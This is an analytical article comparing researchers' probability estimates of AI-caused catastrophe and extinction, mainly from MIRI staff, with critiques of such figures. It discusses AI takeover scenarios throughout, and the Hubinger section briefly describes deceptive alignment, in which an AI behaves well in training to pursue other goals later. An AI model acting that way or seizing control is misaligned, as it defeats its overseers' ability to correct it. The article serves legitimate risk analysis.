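The best-known example is the "Death With Dignity" post, which Yudkowsky published on April Fools' Day 2022. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and suggested that people aim to help it "die with slightly more dignity". He measured dignity in humanity's log-odds of survival, with one unit for each doubling of the odds. Doubling the odds raises a 50% chance of survival to 67%, but a 0.1% chance only to 0.2%. Both gains count as one unit, so people can value their work even if they expect humanity not to survive.

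The LessWrong commenter Orthonormal later told Yudkowsky that P(doom) was a predictable outgrowth of this post, because the post described success in terms of remote log-odds. Yudkowsky replied that he had only urged people to improve the odds, and that the post "at no point tried to give an absolute number". The term is older than the post, so Orthonormal can't be right about its origin, but the post may have helped it spread.

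Yudkowsky's reply is mostly fair. The post's one rough figure is about the past, when he had fought hardest because humanity's chance of survival seemed to be around 50%. He also wrote that doubling the present chance would only take it "from 0% to 0%". Bensinger explained soon afterwards, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares approved, that the zeros weren't literal. If they were ordinary rounded figures, the doubled chance would be below 0.5% and the present one below 0.25%, which would imply a probability of doom above 99.75%. Bensinger also denied that everyone on MIRI's research team put the chance of success below 5%, and cited his 2021 survey as evidence.

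*The Problem*, which MIRI posted on LessWrong on 5 August 2025, calls extinction the "expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like present methods, and the "default outcome" if governments don't intervene to halt development. It also says that if MIRI's research leadership had to give a probability of extinction "in the absence of an aggressive near-term policy response", it would be "upward of 90%".

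This is probably the best single figure for the views of MIRI's research leaders, who chose the wording themselves, named the event and stated the condition. However, it has no deadline, and other MIRI researchers may disagree with it.

The leadership's figure also doesn't imply an overall P(doom) above 90%. If an aggressive response had a 25% chance of happening and would remove the danger completely, the overall probability could be as low as 0.75 × 0.90, or about 68%. MIRI has not said how likely it thinks that response is. The three lower answers to Bensinger's second question in 2021, from 66% to 70%, are therefore compatible with that figure, although they concerned a slightly different event.

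The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is also conditional, and *The Problem* makes the same claim in nearly the same words. Someone certain that the title is true could still have a P(doom) of 30% if they thought there was only a 30% chance that anyone would build it.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject even 99.999% certainty, although "everyone dies" taken literally means 100%. But they clearly mean more than "probably". *The title is reasonable*, a defence of their book on LessWrong, invites anyone who believes that everyone *probably* dies, but that it's hard to know, to argue for that view instead.

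The title also combines two predictions, that AI would take over and that nobody would survive. One LessWrong reader was 95% convinced by the argument that a superintelligence built soon would almost certainly take over, but put the chance that a takeover would kill everyone at 10% to 30%.

| Wording | Condition | Probability of extinction that it allows |
|---|---|---|
| "Expected outcome" | Somebody builds superintelligence with roughly present methods | Over 50% |
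| "Default outcome" | Governments don't halt development | Probably over 50% |
| "Upward of 90%" | No aggressive policy response in the near term | Over 90% |
| "Everyone dies" | Somebody builds superintelligence | Literally 100%, but Yudkowsky and Soares reject 99.999% |
| Survival doubling "from 0% to 0%" | None | Literally over 99.75%, but Yudkowsky didn't mean it literally |

### Whether any number is justified

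Critics outside the field have a more basic complaint, that nobody has the data to calculate such a probability. The most detailed version of this argument is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, who was his doctoral student.

They consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Scientists can sometimes calculate a risk from theory, as when they use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often to expect a large one, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance. That leaves personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

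Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasters can defend their judgment by pointing to a good track record, as they often do. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Even under a scoring rule that heavily penalizes overconfidence, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score.

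That calculation matters much less for MIRI's dispute with Carlsmith than for deciding between 1% and one in a million. If one person says 95% and another says 5%, the outcome of a single comparable event would favour one of them over the other by 19 to 1. MIRI and Carlsmith can't test their estimates this way because there are no comparable events.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who already believe in the danger are more likely to join the field and then hear the same message from colleagues. This self-selection is likely at MIRI, since few people would apply to work there if they found its central argument unconvincing.

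The complaint returned in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Jake Gold, a software engineer, objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that the public hears such a figure as an expert estimate based on evidence. Gold accepts that subjective probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, but wants researchers to warn the public without numbers. Two days later, Amanda Shendruk called P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) and argued that it distracts people from harm that AI is already causing. Shendruk's table of examples includes Yudkowsky at over 95%, the figure that has no known original source. Shendruk also changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

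Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts P(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662, Graunt used parish death records to estimate that 36 of every 100 children died before age six, and anyone with the same records could check his calculation.

The usual defence is that Graunt's figure is a frequency, while Yudkowsky's is a probability in the Bayesian sense, a degree of belief that a person can have about an event that has never happened and will happen at most once. On this view, people's beliefs must be consistent with each other and change correctly with new evidence, but they don't require a record of past extinctions. In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), Shapira accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding this basic point. That is too harsh, because they discuss subjective probabilities at length. They deny that such probabilities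 are enough to justify a government imposing costly rules on people who disagree.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, gave a more careful reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argued that words such as "negligible" are also forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves claimed that restricting AI development would increase the risk, so Hickman asked by how much.

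Hickman also gave an example of how giving numbers can reveal differences between people. In it, one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, moves only from 10% to 10.2%.

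The sceptic's numbers cannot all be right. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe after it, gives one in 100,000. That is ten times the sceptic's original estimate for catastrophe by any route. The mistake supports Hickman's argument, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only described the change in words, from "negligible" to "very unlikely".

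Forecasts of the Russian invasion of Ukraine are evidence that subjective forecasting can work without a clear set of precedents. According to Hickman, Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article denying that Russia would invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. But countries have invaded their neighbours many times, and the forecasters got their answer within three months, so their success is weak evidence that anyone can forecast human extinction.

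Both sides are partly right because they want the numbers for different purposes. Soares's "at least 95%" is informative to someone who wants to know what he believes, even though he has no frequency data. A government that wants to know how dangerous AI is would learn little from the number beyond what it could learn from the arguments that led Soares to it.

Leaving out the number doesn't resolve the critics' objection either. Gold asked researchers to warn people without made-up probabilities, and Yudkowsky and Soares do so in the title of their book. But that title expresses far more confidence than Hubinger's "over 10%", and it isn't based on any more data.

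## What changed between 2017 and 2026

No MIRI researcher seems to have publicly given a probability of AI catastrophe in 2017, so nobody can tell whether, or how much, MIRI's estimates have risen since then. The closest things to an estimate from that year are a bet Yudkowsky made on the end of the world and a prediction by Bensinger about what other researchers believed.

### Yudkowsky's bet with Bryan Caplan

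In January 2017, Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan that "nonaligned AI" would end the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if he loses. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on that date. He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control, but not if somebody builds an AGI and lets it act uncontrolled.

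The optimist has to pay first in a bet like this, as Caplan explained in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, because he can't collect after the end of the world. Yudkowsky therefore has the use of $100 for 13 years whatever happens. If he can earn interest at a rate *r* above inflation, and the probability that AI ends the world in time is *p*, he breaks even when

100 × (1 + *r*)¹³ = 200 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ / 2.

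At zero interest, the bet pays for Yudkowsky if his probability of an apocalypse by 2030 is above 50%. At 2%, the $100 grows to $129 by 2030, and the threshold falls to 35%. At 5.5%, the $100 doubles by then, and the threshold is about zero. Caplan thought he was mainly betting that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

The bet is poor evidence that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom by 2030 above 35% or 50%. The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's post how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. A person who can only borrow at more than 5.5% above inflation would gain by taking Caplan's money even if they were certain humanity would survive. The sum is also so small that another reader thought the main uncertainty was whether anyone would remember to settle. A pessimist who did weigh the money carefully would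 accept these terms whether they put the chance of doom at 51% or 99%.

Yudkowsky wanted to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets by getting him to bet on humanity's survival. Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan kept winning. He wrote that the bet with Caplan did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", although he added that survival until 2030 had seemed like the most he could reasonably ask for.

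MIRI staff's expected timeline for AGI is another reason to doubt a figure of 50%. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), the researchers' combined estimate was a "medium-to-high probability" that nobody would have developed AGI by 2035, five years after the bet ends. Yudkowsky may have expected AGI sooner than his colleagues did.

A commenter under Caplan's post described an older bet that is closer to MIRI's central claim. The commenter paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky owes $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a nonaligned superintelligence and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should expect to profit if he gives that combination a probability below 1%. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that such an AI would be built would need to put the chance of surviving it below 2%. The bet has most of the same weaknesses as Caplan's, and the account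 comes from only one party. Still, it is a hint that Yudkowsky was already close to certain of "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" in 2008.

### Bensinger's prediction about the field

In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would give a probability above 10% to a permanent and drastic loss of the future's value caused by the research community's failure to solve a technical safety problem.

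He had based this claim on private correspondence with researchers and used it to criticise 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence at 1% to 10% over the next century. When he repeated the claim in 2021, in the discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, another forum member offered to bet against it and doubted that it had been true even in 2017.

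The 2021 survey provided a rough test of the prediction because its first question was worded similarly. Bensinger reported in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* that 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of the five organisations (58%) answered above 10%. Among technical researchers alone, 10 of 15 (67%) did. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but also that he should have hedged more.

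If the true share were 80% and the respondents were a random sample, a result as low as 11 of 19 would occur about 2% of the time, and one as low as 10 of 15 about 16% of the time. So the prediction looks wrong for the wider group, but the result for technical researchers is weaker evidence against it. All five MIRI respondents answered above 10%, which brought the wider group's result closer to the prediction. Without them, the share falls to 6 of 14, or 43%. Nobody named DeepMind as their employer, so the test covered only four of the five organisations.

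None of this helps show whether MIRI's own estimates rose. Bensinger's prediction was about what most of the field believed, and it treats someone who gives catastrophe an 11% chance the same as someone who gives it 99%.

### What MIRI's staff said from 2015 to 2020

MIRI's staff mostly described the risk in words during these years, and their descriptions were already pessimistic. In *I am Nate Soares, AMA!* (2015), Soares wrote that the default path "leads almost entirely to UFAI" (unfriendly AI). In October 2016, he guessed that humanity had a fairly low probability of success, with wide error bars. If "fairly low" means below 50%, he already thought failure was more likely than not, five years before his estimate of 77%.

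In the same period, Yudkowsky argued that MIRI had a "medium probability of success". When a LessWrong reader asked him to justify this in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, he answered that success most obviously meant actually building a friendly AI. This was an estimate of what one small organisation could achieve, so subtracting it from 100% does not give a P(doom).

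The earliest clear probability from MIRI staff in this period seems to be 50%. Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher there, gave it in April 2020 on the Future of Life Institute podcast *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*. The host asked for the probability of "AI-induced existential risk". Rohin Shah, the other guest, asked whether that was "unconditional on anything" and answered 5%.

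Shlegeris thought Shah was too optimistic that people would coordinate and that powerful AI would arrive gradually. He was almost sure there was a real alignment problem to solve. He gave researchers a 30% chance of finding, in time, alignment methods good and cheap enough for anyone to use. He thought things would probably be reasonably okay with such methods, but saw a "very high probability of doom" without them.

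Those remarks suggest a total above 50%. If doom had a probability of 10% with good methods and 90% without them, the total would be

0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.66.

The 50% estimate requires the figure without good methods to be only about 67%, which is hardly "very high". Shlegeris may have been allowing for the chance that nobody builds such AI. He also warned that he hadn't written the numbers down since changing his mind about many of the inputs, so the 50% is probably accurate only to within about 15 points.

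### The dated figures in order

The table lists the main dated figures from people who were on MIRI's staff when they gave them. It leaves out the 99.5% and "over 95%" attributed to Yudkowsky, because their dates seem to be unknown.

| Date | Speaker | Figure | Event | Condition | What matches the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Buck Shlegeris | 50% | Existential catastrophe | None | – |
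| Spring 2021 | Rob Bensinger | Over 95% | Existential catastrophe | The first AIs to rival top scientists are as opaque as the models of 2020, with no upheaval before then | Event |
| May 2021 | Five researchers | 80% (mean) | Misaligned AI makes the future drastically worse | None | Event, roughly |
| 2021 | Nate Soares | Over 77% | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | None | Condition |
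| Summer 2025 | Nate Soares | At least 95% | Humanity dies out | The world stays on its present course | Speaker |
| August 2025 | MIRI's research leadership | Over 90% | Human extinction | No aggressive policy response in the near term | Event, and nearly speaker and condition |
| Early 2026 | Harlan Stewart | 60% to 90% | Superintelligence kills everyone | None | Event |
| May 2026 | Malo Bourgon | 25% to 75% or more | Things go "really poorly" | Somebody builds sufficiently intelligent systems | Nothing |
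| October 2026 | Nate Soares | Over 50% | No humans left in ten years | None | Nothing |

Most of the movement in these figures comes from changes in the question. Plotted as a single line, they jump from 50% to over 95% within about a year, fall to 77%, rise again by 2025 and then fall again. Only one pair of consecutive figures, from the summer of 2025, nearly matches on speaker, event and condition, and those two figures are too close together to show a trend.

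No MIRI researcher is known to have answered the same question twice, but Soares comes closest. His 2021 answers implied a risk of 90% or 81% if the technology arrives by 2070, depending on how he divided the argument. In 2025 he said at least 95% if the world doesn't change course. In odds, 81% is about 4 to 1, 90% is 9 to 1 and 95% is 19 to 1, so the increase from 90% to 95% is about as large as the gap between his two answers in 2021. The event had also changed, from humans losing control to humans dying out. Soares may have become somewhat more pessimistic, or he may have believed much the same thing throughout.

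AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a table of researchers' figures up to 2023, includes one more dated entry for Yudkowsky, a probability of "~1" in 2022 that AGI kills literally everyone. The source is his essay *AGI Ruin*, where he argues mostly without numbers, so the figure seems to be the compilers' interpretation.

The same table lists two people linked to MIRI who gave more than one figure, and both people's figures fell. Shlegeris went from 50% in 2020 to 25% in 2023, but by then he worked at Redwood Research, not MIRI, and the second figure was for an "AI coup". Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher who was also a MIRI research associate in 2020, went from 33%–50% in 2014 to 5%–30% in 2020. His first figure was for humanity not surviving in the context of artificial superintelligence, and his second was for whether AGI could threaten humanity's survival or permanently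 limit its potential. Because the wording changed, both falls are as hard to interpret as the apparent rises.

Staff changes can also move MIRI's average without anybody changing their mind. If less pessimistic people are more likely to leave, the remaining staff will look more pessimistic every year. Shlegeris's 50% was lower than all five MIRI answers to the 2021 survey's second question, and a sixth respondent at 50% would have lowered the mean from 80% to 75%. Hubinger, whose estimate of "over 10%" within a decade made news in 2026, was also a MIRI researcher in 2020.

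### Shorter timelines

MIRI's strategy updates of 2017, 2020 and 2024 contain no probability of doom, but they record how its leaders' reasoning changed. Their estimates could have risen because AGI seemed closer, because alignment research failed, or because they lost trust in the governments and companies that would have to act.

There is good evidence that timelines shortened. In 2017, MIRI's senior staff already thought AGI was likely to come sooner than they had believed a year or two earlier. They cited the money and talent entering the field, and AlphaGo, which had beaten top players without any large conceptual advance. In the fall of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers and published the results in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. The median researcher expected AGI in nine years, or around 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person said 52.

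In 2017, the researchers together thought there was a fair chance that AGI would not arrive by 2035, but by 2023 most of them expected it before then. The definition of AGI may have changed in between, but probably not by enough to reverse this result. After seeing GPT-4 and its predecessor, some of them also became convinced that building a world-destroying AI might take few or no further advances in algorithms.

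The effect of the technology's earlier arrival on a P(doom) depends on the deadline. It is large for a ten-year figure like the one Soares gave in October 2026, but much smaller for his 2021 estimate, which would rise only from 77% to 90% even if the technology were certain to arrive by 2070. For a figure with no deadline, earlier arrival increases the risk mainly by leaving less time to prepare.

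### Failed research

MIRI was more hopeful about research in 2017. It planned to explain why alignment might need a major research effort over several years, and thought such an effort might be "not too far off from sufficient". That year it also started a mostly secret research programme to find foundations for AI that would be easier to align than systems trained by present methods.

Soares also scored MIRI's public research from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress). He gave 2016 a 5 for logical uncertainty (how to reason when there isn't time to work out every consequence of what one knows). But he gave it only a 2 for value specification (getting the right goals into an AI) and a 1 for error tolerance. He predicted lower scores for 2017 in three of the five areas and no increase in any, at least partly because researchers were moving their time to the secret work.

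Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that by December 2020 that work had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Soares didn't know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or MIRI had carried out the work badly. He said they gave up partly because progress was too slow given how soon AGI might arrive, so the effects of failed research and shorter timelines are hard to separate.

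A failure like this should raise someone's P(doom) only to the extent that they had expected success. Suppose someone in 2017 gave the programme a 10% chance of solving alignment, and put the risk of catastrophe at 80% if it failed and zero if it succeeded. Their P(doom) would have been 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, and the failure would raise it to 80%. MIRI had never been confident that it would succeed, so the programme's failure probably explains an increase of several points, but not a jump from 50% to 95%.

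The leaders' pessimism extended beyond that one programme. By 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares both believed that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to the smarter humans who resulted. A LessWrong reader objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them starting from similar assumptions. Physicists once spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a wrong idea about absolute rest, until Einstein did without it. The objection is a fair reason not to treat MIRI's failure as strong evidence that nobody can succeed in time.

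### Trust in companies and governments

In a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum, MIRI's staff described most of the leading AI teams as "fairly safety-conscious" and OpenAI's researchers as collaborators (MIRI, 2016). Bourgon expected the leading teams to adopt a new alignment tool eagerly if experts could easily see that it worked.

By 2024 MIRI wanted governments to stop those companies. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* set the objective of convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and MIRI believed that nothing less would prevent disaster. MIRI had not necessarily lost trust in the companies. Bourgon's confidence in 2016 was about what companies would do with a working tool, and even a well-meaning company has nothing to adopt if nobody finds one. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI published a dissent from the 2024 strategy, in which she expected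 more from influencing decision-makers at AI labs than from regulation over the next one to three years.

MIRI's trust in governments rose. In 2015, Soares saw only two main routes to safety, building an aligned AGI or coordinating globally on a very large scale, and he thought the first was slightly more promising. In 2016, Bourgon didn't think a law requiring people to build AGI in a certain way was feasible. But in 2023 the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Bourgon attended a Senate forum that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their "p(doom)". Bourgon doesn't give his own answer in his account of the meeting.

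MIRI then reversed Soares's ranking. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes MIRI losing hope of solving alignment in time and gaining hope, "relatively speaking", in international agreements. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but it thought every other plan was worse. On balance, it found the situation "a little less bleak" than a year earlier. So MIRI's P(doom) may well have fallen in 2023, the year after Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post.

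This also affects how to read the high figures from 2025, which assume that governments don't intervene. Suppose that in 2022 someone put the risk without a ban at 90%, and thought there was a 2% chance of a ban that would remove the danger. Their overall estimate was 0.98 × 0.90, or 88%. Two years later they put the risk without a ban at 95% and the chance of a ban at 20%, making their overall estimate 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%. A reporter who quoted only the risk without a ban would conclude that this person had become more pessimistic, even though their overall P(doom) had fallen by 12 points.

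## How the figures compare with other researchers' estimates

The online list that gives Yudkowsky "over 95%" puts both Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving at 50%, although they answered different questions. Irving's figure is the probability that everyone dies, while Christiano's approximates the 46% probability he gives to an irreversibly damaged future, which people might survive.

### Estimates that assume somebody builds powerful AI

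Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, published a breakdown of his views in April 2023. Most of the figures assume that somebody builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and cover the ten years after that. They also take into account people's best efforts to prevent a disaster.

| Event | Christiano's probability (2023) |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| – by AI systems that people build | 15% |
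| – by smarter AI that those systems build later | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years | 20% |
| – because of a takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years | 46% |

Christiano's 46% is the sum of his estimates for takeover (22%), deaths without a takeover (9%) and other failures, such as a permanent dystopia (15%). His answer rises from 20% to 46% when only the event being estimated changes, which multiplies the odds by 3.4. His answers may vary about as much from day to day, since he said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another, a fourfold difference in the odds. He told readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure.

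MIRI's "upward of 90%" assumes that governments don't respond aggressively, while Christiano's figures assume realistic efforts to reduce the risk. A LessWrong commenter who put the risk above 95% if governance fails raised this difference with him. Christiano answered that if nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover, the probability of one by AI that people build would rise from 15% to about 50%. That is much lower than MIRI's figure, even though his assumption is more pessimistic, with even the AI companies doing nothing about the problem. He expected something like 80% to 90% only if nobody *ever* made an effort.

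He agreed that the gap between 50% and 95% was a real disagreement. He felt he had very little idea how serious the problem would be, and no argument had persuaded him that takeover was a strong default.

By September 2026, Christiano sounded closer to MIRI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" as a result. The word "expect" suggests a probability above 50% for losing control, under a condition much like MIRI's. His claim about deaths is weaker than MIRI's, since "could die" is compatible with almost any probability. Readers of the statement understood that he had softened its tone because he was becoming a director, so the wording may understate his concern.

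Irving has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he gave about a 50% chance that "we all die because of the development of smarter-than-human AI systems". He says the figure isn't precise. He chose a number near 50% because researchers haven't settled several of the most basic disputes about AI, and he doesn't expect them to do so in time.

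It isn't clear whether this figure assumes that superintelligence is built. The online list adds the note "if artificial superintelligence is created", but the essay doesn't state that condition, and it counts human actions among the things that determine the odds. The condition probably makes little difference as far as technical feasibility goes, because he expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years, according to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, an introduction to an interview with him. It matters more if much of his hope rests on people stopping development. He wants a pause now, and said in the interview that agreement among fewer than ten people could be enough to slow development. If, for example, he thinks there is a 30% chance that people stop in time, and that stopping would remove the danger, his estimate of the risk if they carry on would be 0.50 /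 0.70, or 71%, which is much closer to MIRI's figure than 50% is.

### Former MIRI staff and advisers

Evan Hubinger's "over 10%" looks low beside the figures from MIRI's leaders, but he used to work at MIRI and has also given a much higher estimate. In the 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, he described moving to MIRI after an internship at OpenAI. In a 2022 LessWrong discussion, he wrote that he usually gave an unconditional probability of about 80% for existential catastrophe from AI. He put about 60% on a catastrophe from deceptive alignment alone, in which an AI behaves well during training only because that helps it pursue other goals later.

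It is unclear when Hubinger left MIRI for Anthropic, so this 80% may not belong among the MIRI staff's figures. The figure matches the mean of the five MIRI answers to the second question in Bensinger's 2021 survey.

Hubinger's 80% estimate and the 10% he gave after joining an AI company cover different risks. The 80% was for existential risk, and in the same discussion he estimated that about 80% of that risk consisted of outcomes in which humanity doesn't die out. That leaves 0.80 × 0.20, or 16%, for extinction, which he rounded to 20%. His 2026 figure is also for extinction, but it is a minimum and covers only the next ten years, so he could have held the same views in both years.

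In 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who had given 50% when he worked at MIRI in 2020, put the probability of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague at Redwood Research, that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to extinction. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 9% chance of extinction. Greenblatt counts extinction up to 300 years after the takeover, so the probability that humanity dies out within the decade would be lower. But Greenblatt also expects a takeover to kill around half of the people then alive, so 9% understates how many deaths Shlegeris expects.

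Roman Yampolskiy, the former research adviser, gives a far higher probability than anyone else. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) puts his estimate at 99%, the lowest of the figures attributed to him. People who have worked with MIRI evidently don't all share the views of its present leaders, and some differ from each other more than Soares differs from Carlsmith.

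### Losing control and dying out

Hubinger and Shlegeris think that most AI catastrophes would leave some people alive. So does an unnamed computer science professor on the alignment team of a major AI lab, whose views appear in AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*. The professor gives an 85% chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity by 2100, but a 25% chance that it causes extinction by then. The table divides the narrower figure by the wider one for each person.

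| Person | Wider catastrophe | Extinction or mass death | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano (2023) | 46%, irreversibly damaged future | 20%, most humans die | 43% |
| Unnamed professor | 85%, permanent disempowerment | 25%, extinction | 29% |
| Shlegeris (2026) | 35%, takeover within ten years | 9%, extinction | 25% |
| Hubinger (2022) | 80%, existential catastrophe | 16%, extinction | 20% |

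For MIRI's leaders, the share is close to 100%. The professor's 85% estimate for disempowerment is a little higher than the 2021 MIRI average, but the professor's estimate for extinction is far below MIRI's "upward of 90%".

Some people outside MIRI also think that an AI catastrophe would probably mean extinction. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told Shapira in 2025 that his P(doom) was about 12% and his probability of extinction by 2050 was at least 9%, so extinction makes up at least three-quarters of his P(doom). Buterin considers catastrophe far less likely than Hubinger did in 2022, but he considers extinction more likely if a catastrophe happens.

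The main disagreement is over whether an AI with the wrong goals would care about people at all. Christiano thinks humans might survive a takeover because the AI would care about them a little, which could happen if its values were complicated and messy or included some ordinary morality. Soares expects the AI to be indifferent to people, which would be fatal. Evidence from present systems can't settle the question, because it is about the exact goals of an AI that doesn't exist yet.

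A figure for extinction alone can also make someone look more optimistic than they are. AI Impacts' *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence* reports that Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% to 10%. This is well below the unnamed professor's 25%, but it doesn't include the chance that humanity loses control and survives.

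### The next ten years

Only a few people have given figures for the near future that are specific enough to set beside Soares's "more than 50%".

| Person | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares (2026) | No humans left | Ten years | Over 50% |
| Buck Shlegeris (2026) | AI takeover | Ten years | About 35% |
| Paul Christiano (2026) | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Three years | 15% |
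| Evan Hubinger (2026) | Human extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |

Soares's and Hubinger's estimates are the most comparable because they cover the same event and period and were given within five weeks of each other. If both are near their stated minimums, Soares's odds are nine times Hubinger's. But "over 10%" could also mean 40%.

News reports also differ on whether Hubinger attached a condition to his estimate. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, describes the 10% as the risk "without proper safeguards" and adds that Hubinger considers the current risks low. Neither Axios nor Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* mentions a condition, and the latter quotes him as saying Anthropic is "trying its best". The figure is probably unconditional, in which case it already allows for whatever safeguards Hubinger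 expects companies to adopt. Maxwell's headline also drops "over", as headlines about Soares dropped "at least" the year before.

Irving thought the recent warnings understated how severe the situation was. His essay came out less than a month after Hubinger's post, and his 50% estimate is for the same event but has no ten-year limit, though he says that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome.

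Christiano's figures cover a shorter period but imply a high risk per year. He put the all-things-considered probability at 4% for the first year and 15% for the first three, which implies an average risk of about 6% a year in the second and third. If the risk stayed at that level, the total after ten years would be about 44%. Christiano hasn't given a ten-year figure and may expect the yearly risk to fall, for example if developers slow down or find better alignment methods. Still, his 15% seems much less reassuring than it sounds, and is perhaps not far from Shlegeris's 35% for a similar event.

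Shlegeris's and Christiano's estimates for losing control in the near future are fairly close to Soares's figure. Their estimates for extinction seem much lower, because they expect many people to survive a takeover.

Geoffrey Hinton has given a figure for a longer period, 20 years. MIRI quotes him as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would tell them there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in that time. In August 2026 he told CNN, according to Axios, that anyone estimating such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", but he still gave a range of 10% to 20%.

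### High figures from people outside MIRI

Some people outside MIRI give very high numbers, as its leaders do. The people in this table don't work at MIRI, though Critch was once a research fellow there.

| Person | Known for | P(doom) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark | Physicist, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute | Over 90% | April 2025 |
| Connor Leahy | Co-founder of the AI research group EleutherAI | 90% or more | November 2024 |
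| Andrew Critch | Co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality | 85% | November 2024 |
| David Duvenaud | Computer scientist at the University of Toronto | 85% | April 2025 |
| Dan Hendrycks | Director of the Center for AI Safety | Over 80% | December 2023 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Former OpenAI researcher, founder of the AI Futures Project | 70% to 80% | April 2025 |

These figures mostly come from podcasts and posts, and people repeat them without saying what event they refer to, by when, or under what conditions. They show that people outside MIRI also give a P(doom) above 70%, but not whether Tegmark is more pessimistic than Soares. They also aren't independent of MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares have been publishing the case for catastrophe for years, and some of the people in the table may have raised their estimates after reading it.

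Kokotajlo's estimates are the easiest to interpret, because he gave 65% in his review of Carlsmith's report. His later overall figure of 70% to 80% could just mean that he now expects the technology sooner. By contrast, Hendrycks gave about 20% only two years before he gave "over 80%". In odds, that is a sixteenfold increase, larger than any documented change for a MIRI researcher.

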